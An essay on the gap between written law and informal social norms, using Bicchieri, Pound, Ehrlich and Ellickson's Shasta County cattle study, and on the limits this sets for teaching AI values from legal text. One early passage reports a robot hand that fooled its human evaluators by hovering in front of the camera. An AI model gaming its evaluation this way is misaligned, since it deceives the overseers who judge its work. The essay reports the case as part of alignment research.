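# The gap between law and informal social norms as a limit on learning norms from legal text

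## Legal text, social norms and the proposal to learn one from the other

Law and informal social norms both govern how people behave, but they often differ. Staring at a stranger across a train carriage is legal in most places unless it amounts to harassment, though most passengers would think it rude, and the stranger may glare back, change seats or complain. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a similar rule, against staring at people one passes by, as an example in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. She notes that no code contains the rule and that people can learn it only by trial and error. Someone who had read only the statutes would correctly conclude that the law lets passengers stare, but would not know to advise them against it.

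Some researchers suggest that AI systems learn a society's values from legal texts, which include statutes, regulations, court opinions, contracts, treatises and the other written products of legal institutions. The proposal is meant to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human goals and values. But scholars who study how law works in practice have found since the early twentieth century that people often live by unwritten norms that the law does not address or that differ from it. A system that learned right conduct from law alone could miss much of what people expect of one another.

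### Legal rules and social norms

*Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) defines a legal rule as an explicit and mandatory rule that the state has formally established. It specifies whom it binds, what rights and duties they have, when it applies and what penalty follows a breach. A social norm is an unwritten rule that people in a group follow largely because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. It is much less specific than a legal rule and often unspoken, and usually nobody can say when it began. People enforce it with praise and status, or with gossip, ridicule or ostracism. This contrast holds for most purposes, but Bicchieri's definition of a legal rule fits a speed limit better than it fits the law of negligence, which requires "reasonable" care and leaves a judge or jury to look outside the text for what that means.

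Bicchieri made this idea exact in *The Rules We Live By*. Take a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions. Each of these people knows that R exists and applies to S. Each also prefers to conform to R in S, provided that two expectations hold:

- an empirical expectation, that enough other people in P conform to R in S;
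- a normative expectation, that enough other people in P expect her to conform. Some people need to believe in addition that those others want her to conform and may reward or punish her.

The condition introduced by "provided" matters most, because it distinguishes following a social norm from acting on some other motive. A person is following a social norm if she would drop the behaviour on learning that nobody else kept to it, or that nobody expected it of her.

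On this account, social norms apply to situations in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator nothing. A player who cares only about the payoff defects whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A person who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting against a cooperator third, and cooperating with a defector last. Her best response is therefore to match the other player's choice. The norm has turned a conflict into a coordination problem, whose outcome depends on what each player expects of the other. A reader could learn from a written statement of the rule that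 it exists, but not whether people still expect each other to keep it.

Behaviour alone does not show whether a norm exists. Bicchieri distinguishes people who would follow a norm if their expectations were met from those who actually follow it, so a norm can exist even when hardly anyone acts on it. Her example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 account of the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and thereby create a debt. An observer counting favours would have seen very few, and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of returning them. Later anthropologists have disputed Turnbull's portrait of the Ik, but the example illustrates the point even if his account is wrong.

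H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, drew a related distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A group has a habit when its members only behave alike. It has a rule when at least some of them also treat the behaviour as a standard for everyone. They criticise people who depart from it, think the criticism justified, and say what one "ought" to do. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. An observer who watched a junction for long enough could predict that cars will stop when the light turns red without understanding that drivers take the red light as a reason to stop. Hart meant the distinction to cover law as well as custom, and he thought people could accept a rule without thinking it morally good.

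Bicchieri argues that a norm can survive even when most of those who follow it privately dislike it, because each assumes the others comply out of conviction. She suggests that wearing the veil works this way for some Muslim women. Social psychologists call this condition pluralistic ignorance. Because people may keep firmly to a norm without valuing it, inferring a society's values from its conduct is risky.

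Habits, conventions and personal moral beliefs are easy to confuse with social norms. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a habit, since people do it whether or not they expect others to. Putting the fork to the left of the plate is a convention. People follow it because others do, and it needs little enforcement because nobody gains by breaking it. An official who refuses bribes in an office where everyone else takes them is acting on a personal moral belief, which does not depend on other people. Bicchieri separates social from moral norms by asking whether people would accept the excuse "everyone does it". Most would accept it from someone who has not paid his dues to a club that nobody pays, but almost no one would accept it from a soldier who had killed prisoners. She allows that the border between social and moral norms is open to debate.

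Bribery also shows that law, personal conviction and social norms can differ over the same act. *The Rules We Live By* describes a culture in which the law forbids bribing officials and many individuals condemn it, yet people pay and tolerate bribes. Bicchieri thinks that knowing a person condemns corruption would not help much in predicting whether she will pay. Bicchieri also reports that many studies in social psychology find no correlation between people's own beliefs about right conduct and what they do, while their beliefs about what their group thinks right predict behaviour more reliably. These gaps are a problem for learning norms from law, and equally for learning them by asking individuals for their moral opinions.

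### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the text that actually came next more probable. Over many repetitions the model learns whatever helps it predict, including grammar, facts, and the ways writers praise, excuse and condemn. In later tuning, which uses much less data, people or other AI systems judge the model's outputs against specifications usually written by the developer, and further training makes the favoured kind of output more likely. Most of what a model can draw on comes from pretraining, and tuning steers how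 the model uses it. Pretraining data already includes case law, legislation, patents and treatises, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), and researchers have also assembled purely legal collections such as the Pile of Law. Law could also enter at the tuning stage, as the standard by which people or AI systems judge outputs.

### Law Informs Code

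In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) makes the case for AI systems learning from law. He starts from a technical problem. Nobody can write down in advance how desirable every action would be in every situation, so developers train systems on a simplified measure of what they want, and systems exploit the simplification. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball, rewarding it when human evaluators watching through a camera judged that it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping.

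Nay observes that lawyers have faced a version of this problem for centuries. Neither contracting parties nor legislators can foresee every situation their contracts or statutes will cover, so legal systems have built up methods for applying incomplete instructions to new circumstances, and a vast written record of people doing so. Nay wants AI to learn from both. Contract law and the duties of trustees and advisers would help a system understand what the person it serves wants. The system would learn from public law how to treat everyone else, and chiefly what not to do to them. He describes public law as an "up-to-date knowledge base of democratically endorsed values". For example, a ban on using a phone while driving indicates that lawmakers think this is dangerous, and a ban on discrimination against gay employees may communicate a widely held attitude.

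Nay prefers law to the alternatives other researchers have favoured. Some researchers ask members of the public to label situations as right or wrong, but there is no agreed way to decide whose labels count or to check them, and the labels soon go out of date. Polls are rarely local, cover only mainstream issues, and their results change with the wording of the question. The beliefs of AI developers have no public mandate. Moral philosophy offers many theories but no accepted way to choose between them or to update the choice for a whole society. Nay argues that law does better on all these counts. Courts can settle what it means, and legislatures revise it as opinion changes. Citing the legal scholar Richard McAdams, he adds that legislators have a motive to judge public attitudes correctly, because they may lose their seats if they don't. He also argues that companies fear liability, so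 they are more likely to deploy a system that keeps them within the law than one that merely maximises moral goodness.

Several of these reasons concern legitimacy rather than accuracy. People may have good reason to respect a statute because an elected body passed it and a court interpreted it, but that does not make it an accurate record of what they expect of one another. McAdams's point about elections does concern accuracy, but it applies only to matters that come before a legislature and that voters notice, which excludes norms such as not staring at people on trains.

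Nay concedes that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power" and so does not aggregate citizens' preferences perfectly. Interest groups influence legislation, and legal data carry racial and gender biases. He proposes weighting laws by how well they express the public's views, including the views of groups that lawmakers have historically marginalised, but leaves how to calculate the weights as an open research problem.

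He also grants that law is silent on many values that people hold, and that AI systems will need guidance from ethics where law is silent or prejudiced. Part of that guidance would come from an ethical framework chosen by the person the system serves. He notes that existing models already predict people's judgements of everyday situations reasonably well, and he regards that ability as a useful supplement to law. He suggests that the law's silence is also informative, but it can have opposite explanations. A legislature may leave a matter alone because nobody cares about it, or because people care a great deal and manage it well among themselves, and the two cases look the same in the statute book.

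The survey by Kolt and colleagues broadens Nay's programme and related work into a field it calls legal alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that follow legal rules and draw on legal principles and methods. The field covers complying with the content of law, using legal interpretation to guide a system's decisions, and borrowing legal structures such as the duty of loyalty. The survey presents all three as a minimum that other approaches should supplement.

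The move from Nay's knowledge base to compliance combines two uses of law. The first treats law as evidence of how people think one should behave, and the second treats it as an authority to obey whatever people think. A speed limit binds drivers even on a road where everyone exceeds it and nobody minds, but there it is poor evidence of how people expect each other to drive. A gap between law and social norms therefore threatens the first use directly and the second much less obviously. The first use raises the questions of how much of people's everyday sense of what one ought to do is in legal text, and what follows for a model that learns from it.

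## Law in books, law in action and living law

Roscoe Pound and Eugen Ehrlich did the most to draw attention to the gap between law and life, but they described different gaps. Pound, an American jurist who later became dean of Harvard Law School, compared written rules with what courts and other officials did with them. Ehrlich, a professor of Roman law in the far east of Austria-Hungary, compared the state's rules with the rules that families, farmers and traders lived by. Later writers have often conflated the two comparisons. A system that learns from legal text faces both gaps, but it could learn a good deal about Pound's from court records and much less about Ehrlich's.

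### Pound's law in action

Pound (1910), in *Law in Books and Law in Action*, opened with a scene from Mark Twain. Tom Sawyer and Huck Finn want to dig Jim, a runaway slave, out of the cabin where he is held captive. Huck suggests using some old pickaxes, but Tom insists on case-knives, a kind of table knife, because the prisoners in his adventure books always dig with them. After hours of digging, with blisters and little progress, Tom takes up a pickaxe but keeps calling it a case-knife. Pound thought the law had always worked this way, with lawyers agreeing that an old rule must not change, doing what the new situation requires, and describing the result in the language of the old rule.

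Pound's examples came mostly from courts, juries and the police. Juries softened harsh rules by ignoring the judge's instructions, and Pound called this lawlessness the great corrective of law in practice. Written law protected suspects from having to incriminate themselves, but police forced answers out of them by the rough questioning known as the third degree. Pound blamed these departures from written law on legal thinking that had lost touch with ideas of social justice, rigid and individualist legislation, and slow, complicated and expensive procedure. He wanted statutes to guide judges but leave them wide freedom to fit the law to individual cases.

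Pound also drew the contrast more broadly, between the rules that purport to govern people's dealings with one another and the rules that actually do. That wording covers much more than courtrooms, which helps explain why so many readers have taken "law in action" to include everything people do. In most of his examples, though, someone in an official role departs from a written rule.

### Ehrlich's living law

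Ehrlich taught at the University of Czernowitz in Bukovina, an Austrian province now divided between Ukraine and Romania. Armenians, Germans, Romanians, Ruthenians, Jews, Roma and several other peoples lived there under a single Austrian civil code. In *Fundamental Principles of the Sociology of Law* (1913), he distinguished legal propositions from rules of conduct, which jurists of his day treated as the same thing. As Konzen and Bordini explain in *Sociology of law against legal dogmatics*, legal propositions are written instructions to courts and agencies on how to decide a dispute, while rules of conduct are what members of a family, a village or a trade recognise as binding and act on every day. Ehrlich thought that people follow rules of conduct to avoid a quarrel at home, keep their job or protect their name in the neighbourhood, and seldom because they fear a court.

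Ehrlich called these rules living law, "the law which dominates life itself", whether or not they appear in any legal proposition. Nelken (2008), in *Eugen Ehrlich, Living Law, and Plural Legalities*, cites two of his examples: young people who hand their wages to their parents, and businessmen who do not insist that their debtors pay. The Austrian code gave children a right to their own earnings, but Ehrlich reported that among Romanian peasants in Bukovina, a father or mother came each month to collect the pay of a child in service, and the children regarded resistance as unheard of.

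Ehrlich told jurists to look for living law by reading contracts, leases and wills, and by watching how people dealt with one another. He also warned them not to rely too much on documents, because parties put clauses into a contract that they intend to apply only if they end up in court. His warning also applies to the proposal to train AI on legal text, which includes contracts, because a lease shows what the parties could demand of each other but may be a poor guide to what they actually demand.

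The evidence from Bukovina is thinner than its fame suggests. Ehrlich ran a seminar on living law from 1909 to 1914, according to Rehbinder (2007), in *Die politischen Schriften des Rechtssoziologen Eugen Ehrlich*, and published a questionnaire about the living law of the province's peoples. He planned a volume of his fieldwork, but Machura (2022), in *Unfinished Business*, reports that the First World War ended the project. Machura adds that people who read only the rural studies mistake Ehrlich for a specialist in traditional custom, although he was at least as interested in modern industrial society.

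In *Litigious Bukovina*, the historian Fuchs (2021) used the monarchy's legal statistics to show that Bukovina had an extraordinarily high rate of litigation. He attributes this to economic hardship and, most likely, to the unintended effects of civil procedure reforms. His finding is compatible with Ehrlich's account, since people can sue over a debt and still hand their wages to their parents, but it rules out the idea that living law flourished there because people didn't use state law.

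### Why the two gaps differ

Pound admired Ehrlich and wrote the introduction to the English translation of his book, and many American readers learned of living law through Pound's account of it. In a 1984 article, *Law in Action or Living Law?*, the sociologist of law David Nelken tried to separate living law from Pound's law in action. Looking back on that article in a later chapter, *Ehrlich's Legacies*, he says that Pound's summary obscured what was still useful in Ehrlich. The gap Pound described is between a rule and how officials apply it, or fail to, but much of what interested Ehrlich never reaches an official.

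If every judge, juror and police officer in Bukovina had followed the civil code to the letter, Pound's gap between law in books and law in action would have closed. The peasant's daughter would still have given her wages to her mother, because she would never have considered suing to keep them. Better enforcement brings official conduct closer to the text but may not change private conduct.

Legal text also records more of law in action than of living law. Published opinions are a record of law in action, so someone who reads them alongside the statutes can see courts stretching a rule or quietly abandoning it. But the opinions omit much of what juries decide without giving reasons and much of what police do in the street. Even less of living law is recorded, because people who follow it rarely have reason to explain it to a judge.

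### Five ways in which text and norm come apart

A reader of legal text can misjudge social norms in several ways that Pound's and Ehrlich's contrasts are too coarse to distinguish. The text may have no rule on the matter, contain a different rule from the one people follow, grant a right whose use people disapprove of, forbid something that officials tolerate, or leave the decision to a standard outside the text.

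The law mostly doesn't cover how people queue for a cinema ticket. People know that a newcomer goes to the back, and that someone may keep a place for a friend who has gone to the toilet but not for ten friends who have yet to arrive. They enforce these rules with a cough, a stare or a sharp remark. Reading more legal text would add little to what a reader could learn about them. A judgment in an assault case might mention that the fight began when one man pushed in front of another, and a reader could infer that people resent queue-jumping. The exceptions would be much harder to infer, because disputes over keeping a friend's place hardly ever reach court.

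A diner in an American restaurant normally owes only the amount on the bill, but the waiter expects a tip of about a fifth more. Nelken recalls that the philosopher Morris Cohen, an early critic of Ehrlich, used tipping as an example of a custom that nobody gains anything by calling law. Reading more of the law would reveal part of this custom. Federal wage law lets employers count tips towards the minimum wage, which would make little sense if few people tipped. Federal tax law requires large restaurants to allocate the shortfall among their staff when reported tips fall below 8 per cent of sales, but a diner who took that figure for the customary tip would leave too little.

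The law sometimes gives people a right that they are expected not to use. In common-law countries a host can generally tell a dinner guest to leave at any time and for any reason, and a guest who refuses becomes a trespasser. A host who did this over a spilt glass of wine would lose her friends. American at-will employment, which lets an employer dismiss someone without giving a reason, raises the same problem with more at stake. Reading more legal text could mislead a learner here, because treatises state the host's right clearly and the reported cases involve owners who did order someone off their land, leaving out the much larger number who put up with an annoying guest.

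A statute that officials rarely enforce is called a dead letter. New York made adultery a crime in 1907 and kept it one until November 2024, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed its repeal. The repeal's sponsor, the legislator Charles Lavine, counted about a dozen people charged since 1972 and five convictions. Someone who read only the penal code would have assumed that the police dealt with adultery. More text helps in this case, because a reader could have noticed the lack of prosecutions in the case reports or found it explained in the papers on the repeal. But this is the gap Pound described, between the text and official practice. Many New Yorkers still thought adultery was wrong while the police ignored it, so a reader who inferred from the lack of prosecutions that nobody minded would have been wrong too.

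An open standard, such as "good faith" or "reasonable care" in negligence law, requires the decision-maker to look outside the text. Many towns forbid "unreasonable noise", and whether an hour of drumming at six in the evening counts depends largely on what the neighbours are used to and what people in such a street put up with. The ordinance relies on the local norm rather than conflicting with it. Reading more legal text would help more with norms like this than with queueing, since judges who apply a standard have to describe the facts and say whether they meet it. But judges mostly rule on disputes that neighbours could not settle, and a ruling about one street may not suit another.

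A careful reader can notice that the statutes contain no rule on queueing, or that they do not specify what counts as "unreasonable", and can then look elsewhere. Tipping, the host's right and the adultery law are more likely to mislead, because the text gives a definite answer in each case and nothing in the provision indicates that people or officials follow a different rule.

### Objections to the idea of a gap

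The Viennese jurist Hans Kelsen attacked Ehrlich's book in a long review in 1915. Konzen and Bordini translate the central passages. Kelsen held that one can study law as a set of norms, which state what people ought to do, or as a part of social reality, which consists of what they do and why. He considered both studies legitimate, but with different objects and methods. A sociologist can establish how people usually act in certain conditions, but cannot conclude from this that anyone is obliged or entitled to do anything. In Kelsen's view, Ehrlich had mixed the two from the start. If he was right, state law and living law are not rivals that could diverge, because state law is a set of duties and living law is only a pattern of behaviour.

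The objection fails because living law is more than behaviour. A norm in Bicchieri's sense also includes people's beliefs about what others expect of them, and Hart makes a similar point about rules in general with his idea of the internal point of view. "Peasants in this village think that a daughter ought to hand over her wages" is a statement of fact, and a sociologist can check it without agreeing with the peasants. *Wait, what are we fighting about*, a recent article on the debate, holds that the two theories are complementary and together cover more of a society's legal order than either does alone.

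Kelsen's distinction is still useful because observing that people always do something does not establish that they think it right. The legal scholar Max Rheinstein made the same point against Ehrlich. Even a correct account of what people expect does not settle whether anyone, or any AI system, should meet those expectations.

Later criticism came from within the sociology of law, where comparing law on the books with practice had become so standard that people called the results "gap studies". *From the Editor*, an introduction to a set of European articles, describes the gap as a fundamental concern of American and European researchers alike. Critics, among them the political scientist Malcolm Feeley in 1976, objected that such studies assume that a law has one clear purpose and then measure how far practice falls short of it. Many laws have no such purpose. Legislators with opposed aims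 agree on vague words, or pass a statute to express disapproval without much caring whether anyone enforces it. New York's adultery law, for example, led to a dozen prosecutions in half a century, which is an almost complete failure if its supporters wanted to jail adulterers, but not if they wanted to declare that adultery was wrong. Silbey and Sarat, in *Critical Traditions in Law and Society Research*, describe the field as concerned with what law does rather than with what it is.

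This is a good argument against calling a law a failure because practice differs from it. It is weaker against a comparison that doesn't depend on the law's purpose, such as comparing what a reader of the text would predict people expect of each other with what those people say they expect. The prediction about tipping would be wrong whatever Congress intended. The argument is stronger against using law as evidence of values. Nay treats a statutory ban as a sign of what lawmakers, and the public they represent, think of the banned conduct. But if the statute was a bargain between people who disagreed, there may be no single attitude for a model to recover from it.

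Patricia Ewick and Susan Silbey, two American sociologists, raised a different difficulty in *The Common Place of Law* (1998). If law is already part of everyday norms, it seems mistaken to speak of a gap between two separate realms. Their study drew on interviews with several hundred people in New Jersey about their everyday troubles. People described the law in three ways, often within the same interview: as a remote and impartial authority, as a game that one can play well or badly, and as a power to dodge or resist. Ewick and Silbey concluded that legal ideas are part of ordinary thinking even when no lawyer or official is present. One of their examples is a resident who digs a parking space out of the snow and leaves an old chair in it. She does not own the street, but she has claimed something like property in the space, and her neighbours recognise the claim. As Nelken puts the general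 finding, ideas of legality shape people's consciousness at least as much as they are produced by it.

Organisations provide further evidence of this mixing. Nelken describes research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade discrimination at work in broad terms and left employers to decide what compliance involved. Employers responded by setting up grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, and this response changed what courts took the law to require. Judges began to treat having these procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, and became less likely to check whether the procedures worked.

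Ewick and Silbey are right that law and everyday life shape each other, but the two can still differ. The resident with the chair borrowed the idea of property from the law and applied it to a public street, where the law would ordinarily give her no exclusive right. A model trained on legal text would probably classify her claim as a kind of ownership, because its training data would include a great deal about possession and labour. It would be less likely to predict that her neighbours honour the claim, or for how many days after a storm. Law can therefore supply many of the concepts people use to think about ordinary conduct and still be a poor guide to where they apply them.

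### Moore's semi-autonomous social field

In 1973 the anthropologist Sally Falk Moore proposed studying the semi-autonomous social field, a set of people who can make rules and induce or force one another to keep them, but who are also open to rules and pressures from the larger society. Her account therefore does not separate rules into two opposed realms. A field may be a trade, a village or a family network. Its members need not belong to a formal organisation, because Moore defined a field by its capacity to make rules and secure compliance.

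One of her two cases was the making of expensive dresses in New York. The union's contract limited working hours, but the trade was seasonal, and in the busy weeks contractors could not finish their orders within the limits. The union's representative overlooked the breaches. Contractors gave him presents, and the people whose cooperation the work required exchanged many kinds of favours. These favours were not legally enforceable, but anyone who refused to return them would soon have found it hard to stay in business.

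The written contract still mattered. The representative had a favour to give only because he could have enforced the limits. An observer who ignored the contract would therefore have missed the source of his power, even though it did not accurately describe the hours people worked.

Moore's other case was the Chagga, who farm the slopes of Kilimanjaro in Tanzania. In 1963 the new socialist government abolished private freehold ownership of land, a major change in property law. But Moore found that Chagga men went on acquiring and using land through their kin and neighbours much as before, because those ties determined which plots a man could get and whose help he could count on. Other reforms, such as the abolition of the chiefs' offices, changed local life more. Outside law does affect a social field, but its effect depends on the arrangements already there.

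In Moore's account, one person belongs to several fields at once. The same woman may owe a favour to a contractor at work, her wages to her parents and a fixed rent to her landlord, and each group has its own means of making her comply. The question of what "society" expects of her is therefore too vague to answer from either a statute book or an opinion poll. Researchers have to go to a particular field to find out how far the state's rules govern it, as Robert Ellickson did among the ranchers of Shasta County, California.

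## Cattle trespass in Shasta County

Ranchers raise beef cattle in Shasta County, at the northern end of California's Central Valley. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) describes what people in the county's north-eastern foothills did when a neighbour's animal strayed onto their land. California has detailed law on the subject, but Ellickson found that neighbours hardly ever used it. He expanded the study into a book, *Order Without Law*, in 1991. Ellickson worked mainly in law and economics, which uses economic methods to study legal rules, and he had gone to Shasta County to test that field's best-known example.

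### Coase's farmer and rancher

In a 1960 article, *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray into a neighbouring farmer's crops. Coase argued that if the two men can bargain freely, the cattle will do the same amount of damage whether or not the law makes the rancher pay for it, even though a rancher who has to pay would seem to have more reason to fence his animals in.

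In this example, the liability rule affects who pays but not whether a fence is built. Suppose cattle destroy $1,500 worth of crops a year, and a fence to stop them costs $900 a year. If the rancher is liable, he builds the fence because it costs less than paying for the crops. If he is not liable, the farmer can offer him between $900 and $1,500 a year to build it, and both gain. If the fence instead costs $2,000 a year, no one builds it. The rancher pays for the crops if he is liable, and the farmer bears the loss if he is not.

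Economists call this the Coase theorem. It assumes zero transaction costs, meaning that it costs nothing to learn the rules, strike a bargain and enforce it. Coase knew that this is never true, and later compared detailed study of such a world to divining the future from the entrails of a goose. But Ellickson thought some of his colleagues treated transaction costs as trivial in any dispute between only two parties, and so might take the story of the farmer and the rancher as a fair description of rural life.

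### Open and closed range

Shasta County was a good place for a test because the law on straying cattle varied within the county. The traditional English rule makes livestock owners strictly liable for damage by trespassing animals, so they must pay even if they took every reasonable care. California rejected this rule in 1850, when it had many cattle and few farms, and let landowners recover damages only if they had fenced their land. As farming spread, the legislature restored the English rule in most of the state, but in 1915 it exempted six northern counties. In 1945 it gave Shasta County's elected Board of Supervisors the power to "close the range" in parts of the county.

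In closed range the English rule applies. In open range, which covers most of the county's rural land, the owner of cattle generally owes nothing for trespass damage, even if he was careless. The terms refer to the law and not to the presence of fences, since most ranchers in open range fence their land anyway. Open range also has exceptions. An owner is still liable there if:

- he meant his cattle to trespass, for example by driving them onto someone else's land;
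- they broke through or jumped a "lawful fence" enclosing the whole property, which a statute defines as at least three tight strands of barbed wire, on firm posts no more than 16½ feet apart, with one strand at least four feet above the ground;
- the animals were goats, pigs or vicious dogs.

A landowner anywhere in the county may drive stray cattle off with reasonable force, but generally may not kill or injure them.

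In 1973 the supervisors closed 56 square miles around Round Mountain after residents petitioned them about cattle that wandered down from the mountains every summer. Local cattlemen called the area Caton's Folly, after John Caton, a supervisor who had voted for the closure. In February 1982 the board rejected a petition to close another 96 square miles next to it, around Oak Run. An investigator could therefore compare people on either side of a legal boundary and ask what changed when it was drawn.

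### The design of the study

Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: eleven ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", lots of five to forty acres that mostly belonged to retirees and people who had moved from the cities. Fifty were with specialists, including judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters, fence contractors and county officials. A few people belonged to both groups.

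He concentrated on the southern edge of Caton's Folly, a straight line eight miles long that ran from foothills up into mountain forest. None of the people who drew it lived nearby, and he thought its position was close to random. If the boundary had followed the terrain, or separated ranchers from commuters, it would have been hard to tell whether a difference in behaviour came from the law or from the land and the people on it.

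He checked what landowners told him against court files and aerial photographs, which federal agencies had taken two months before the 1973 closure and again seven years after it. A specialist who compared the photographs found no change in land use that cast doubt on the interviews. But the photographs were taken from too high up to show fences or individual animals. The courts did not index cases by subject, so he relied partly on the memories of judges and clerks. His finding that the closure made no difference to fences therefore rests mostly on what people told him.

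### What people knew of the law

Ellickson asked 25 landowners whether they lived in open or closed range, and 21 answered correctly. He warned that this result was probably unusual, because a furious political fight over closing the range at Oak Run had ended only months before. Only three of the 11 landowners who were asked and answered whether they had known the type of range when they bought their land said they had.

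Nobody Ellickson met, lay or professional, had a complete working knowledge of the rules. Landowners thought that cattlemen "have the rights" in open range and that trespass victims have them in closed range, but they knew little of the exceptions. Neither of the two most sophisticated open-range ranchers he interviewed knew that a lawful fence would give a farmer a claim against them.

The legal specialists did worse than the landowners on two points. They assumed that a cattle owner in closed range had to pay only if he was negligent, as in most American accident law, whereas the landowners correctly believed that he had to pay regardless. They also had little idea where the closed areas were. One insurance adjuster thought the whole county was closed range, and another thought the term just meant fenced land. Ellickson attributed these mistakes to lack of practice, since trespass claims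 almost never reached a lawyer. The two best-informed people, the county's animal control officer and the state brand inspector, had no legal training but dealt with stray animals almost every day.

### Responsibility, lumping and mental accounts

Every landowner in the sample had suffered at least one trespass by someone else's animals. Almost all of them thought an animal's owner was responsible for what it did, whether the range was open or closed. Cattlemen explained this in moral terms, and one compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that another man's wife had cooked. A lawyer who also ranched told Ellickson that a cattleman was "morally obligated to fence" to protect his neighbour's crops, even in open range, where the law imposed no such duty. When cattle belonging to Kevin O'Hara (all landowners' names are pseudonyms) destroyed a neighbour's corn, worth less than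 $100, O'Hara had to press the neighbour to accept payment. He said he felt responsible and would have felt the same under either legal rule. A model that had learned only the open-range statute would have had no basis for predicting that attitude in open range.

Cattle strayed all the time despite the norm that owners were responsible for them, and neighbours judged an owner by what he did next. Under a second norm, landowners lumped minor losses such as eaten grass, meaning they put up with them without making a claim. The victim telephoned the owner, who thanked him, apologised and came to fetch the animal. Neither regarded the call as a complaint, because the owner stood to lose a valuable animal. If separating the stray from his own herd was too much trouble, the victim often kept it until he next gathered his cattle, which might be months later, and the feed could cost him up to $100.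 The largest ranchers in the sample said they had never charged or paid for such feed. If ranchers could not identify the owner, they took the stray to the auction yard with their own animals so that the brand inspector could trace the owner. The inspector estimated that ranchers brought in about 300 strays a year.

Ellickson suggested two reasons why people tolerated these losses. Thousands of deer and elk came through the foothills every winter and easily jumped the fences, so landowners were used to losing some grass. Most people also expected to be on both sides of a trespass at some time, if only because their dogs got out. If everyone absorbs small losses and the losses are similar, everyone comes out about even and nobody spends time or money on claims.

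When one man's cattle did all the straying, the victim kept a rough mental account of what the other owed him. The account also covered the neighbours' dealings over water, fence repairs, brush burning and the volunteer fire department. A rancher whose cattle had eaten a farmer's hay could be even with him because of a favour over the water supply. People tolerated a small overall imbalance, and some preferred to be owed. Larry Brennan lost six or seven tons of hay, worth between $300 and $500, to cattle belonging to a rancher called Frank Ellis. When Ellis told him to take some hay from his barn, Brennan declined. He partly blamed himself for stacking the hay where there was no fence, and he thought he would have more influence over Ellis if Ellis was in his debt.

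Neighbours usually compensated each other in kind. If your goat ate your neighbour's tomatoes, the right thing was to help him replant them, and an offer of money would have seemed cold. In a closed-range area just south of the county, other cattlemen once rebuked a rancher for agreeing to pay damages, because they thought it set a bad precedent.

### How neighbours dealt with offenders

Frank Ellis tested this system more than anyone else. He moved to the county around 1973, and by 1981 he was running two or three thousand cattle loose in an area where nearly all the other ranchers used fences. His men drove herds across other people's land and grazed them there. Ellickson used the responses of Ellis's neighbours, along with milder cases, to describe four kinds of countermeasure, from least to most serious: self-help, complaints to officials, informal claims for money, and lawsuits.

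Self-help, or enforcing a norm oneself without officials, began with gossip. One resident spread the word that a cattleman had been rude when he came to collect his strays, and received an apology. Some ranching families had lived in the area for generations and worried about the family name. Ellis, a large rancher, did not care what the owners of small lots thought of him. Some of them reported him to the county Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would want the respect of other large ranchers, but he ignored those ranchers too.

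If gossip failed, neighbours thought tougher measures were fair. Two landowners had driven straying cattle somewhere very inconvenient for the owner to fetch them. Six people volunteered that they had threatened to kill an animal if it came back. Ellickson learned the identity of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. One rancher said he had castrated a neighbour's bull after warning a law enforcement official, who had promised to have "deaf ears". Ellickson could not tell how often people resorted to violence, but he thought fear of it was one of the main reasons owners controlled their animals.

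Local norms required more of cattle owners in open range than the law did. They also let victims of trespass do things the law could punish, such as killing the animal, which is a crime in California.

Complaints to officials came mostly from ranchette owners, since long-established ranchers took pride in solving their own problems. The animal control officer would find the owner of the cattle and ask him to collect them. In closed range he might mention impounding or prosecution, but this was largely a bluff. His office impounded only one head of cattle between 1980 and 1982, which was found within a block of the animal shelter. In open range officials could warn a persistent offender that the supervisors might close the range, and cattlemen took this threat more seriously.

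Claims for money were much rarer. The two main insurance companies received fewer than ten trespass claims a year from the whole county, typically because a ranchette family's horse had trampled a neighbour's shrubs. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall one claim by a rancher in twenty years. In most years nobody filed a private lawsuit over straying livestock.

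In the study area Ellickson found two victims who had turned to lawyers. Tom Hailey found a neighbour's cattle on his land, and then a block of salt that the neighbour had evidently put there for them. The salt suggested that the neighbour had lied when he called the trespass an accident. They agreed on a small payment. Doug Heinz, who had a twenty-acre ranchette near Ellis, seized three of Ellis's cattle after they broke through his fence, fed them for three months and sent Ellis a bill. When Ellis refused to pay, Heinz sued him for $750. Ellis sued Heinz in turn, accusing him of shooting two cows, which Heinz denied. Ellis's insurer eventually paid Heinz $400, including $100 towards his lawyer's fees.

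The law favoured the victim in both disputes, and both victims had first tried to settle without a lawyer. Other residents still tended to describe all four men as "odd ducks" or "bad apples". A former county supervisor said that being good neighbours "means no lawsuits". Landowners in closed range, who had the strongest legal rights, spoke about suing in much the same way as those in open range.

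The small sums involved probably account for much of the lack of lawsuits, since it makes no sense to hire a lawyer over $50 worth of grass. They don't explain why ranchers so rarely asked each other for the money, which would have taken only a telephone call, or why they apologised in open range for damage they believed they were free to cause.

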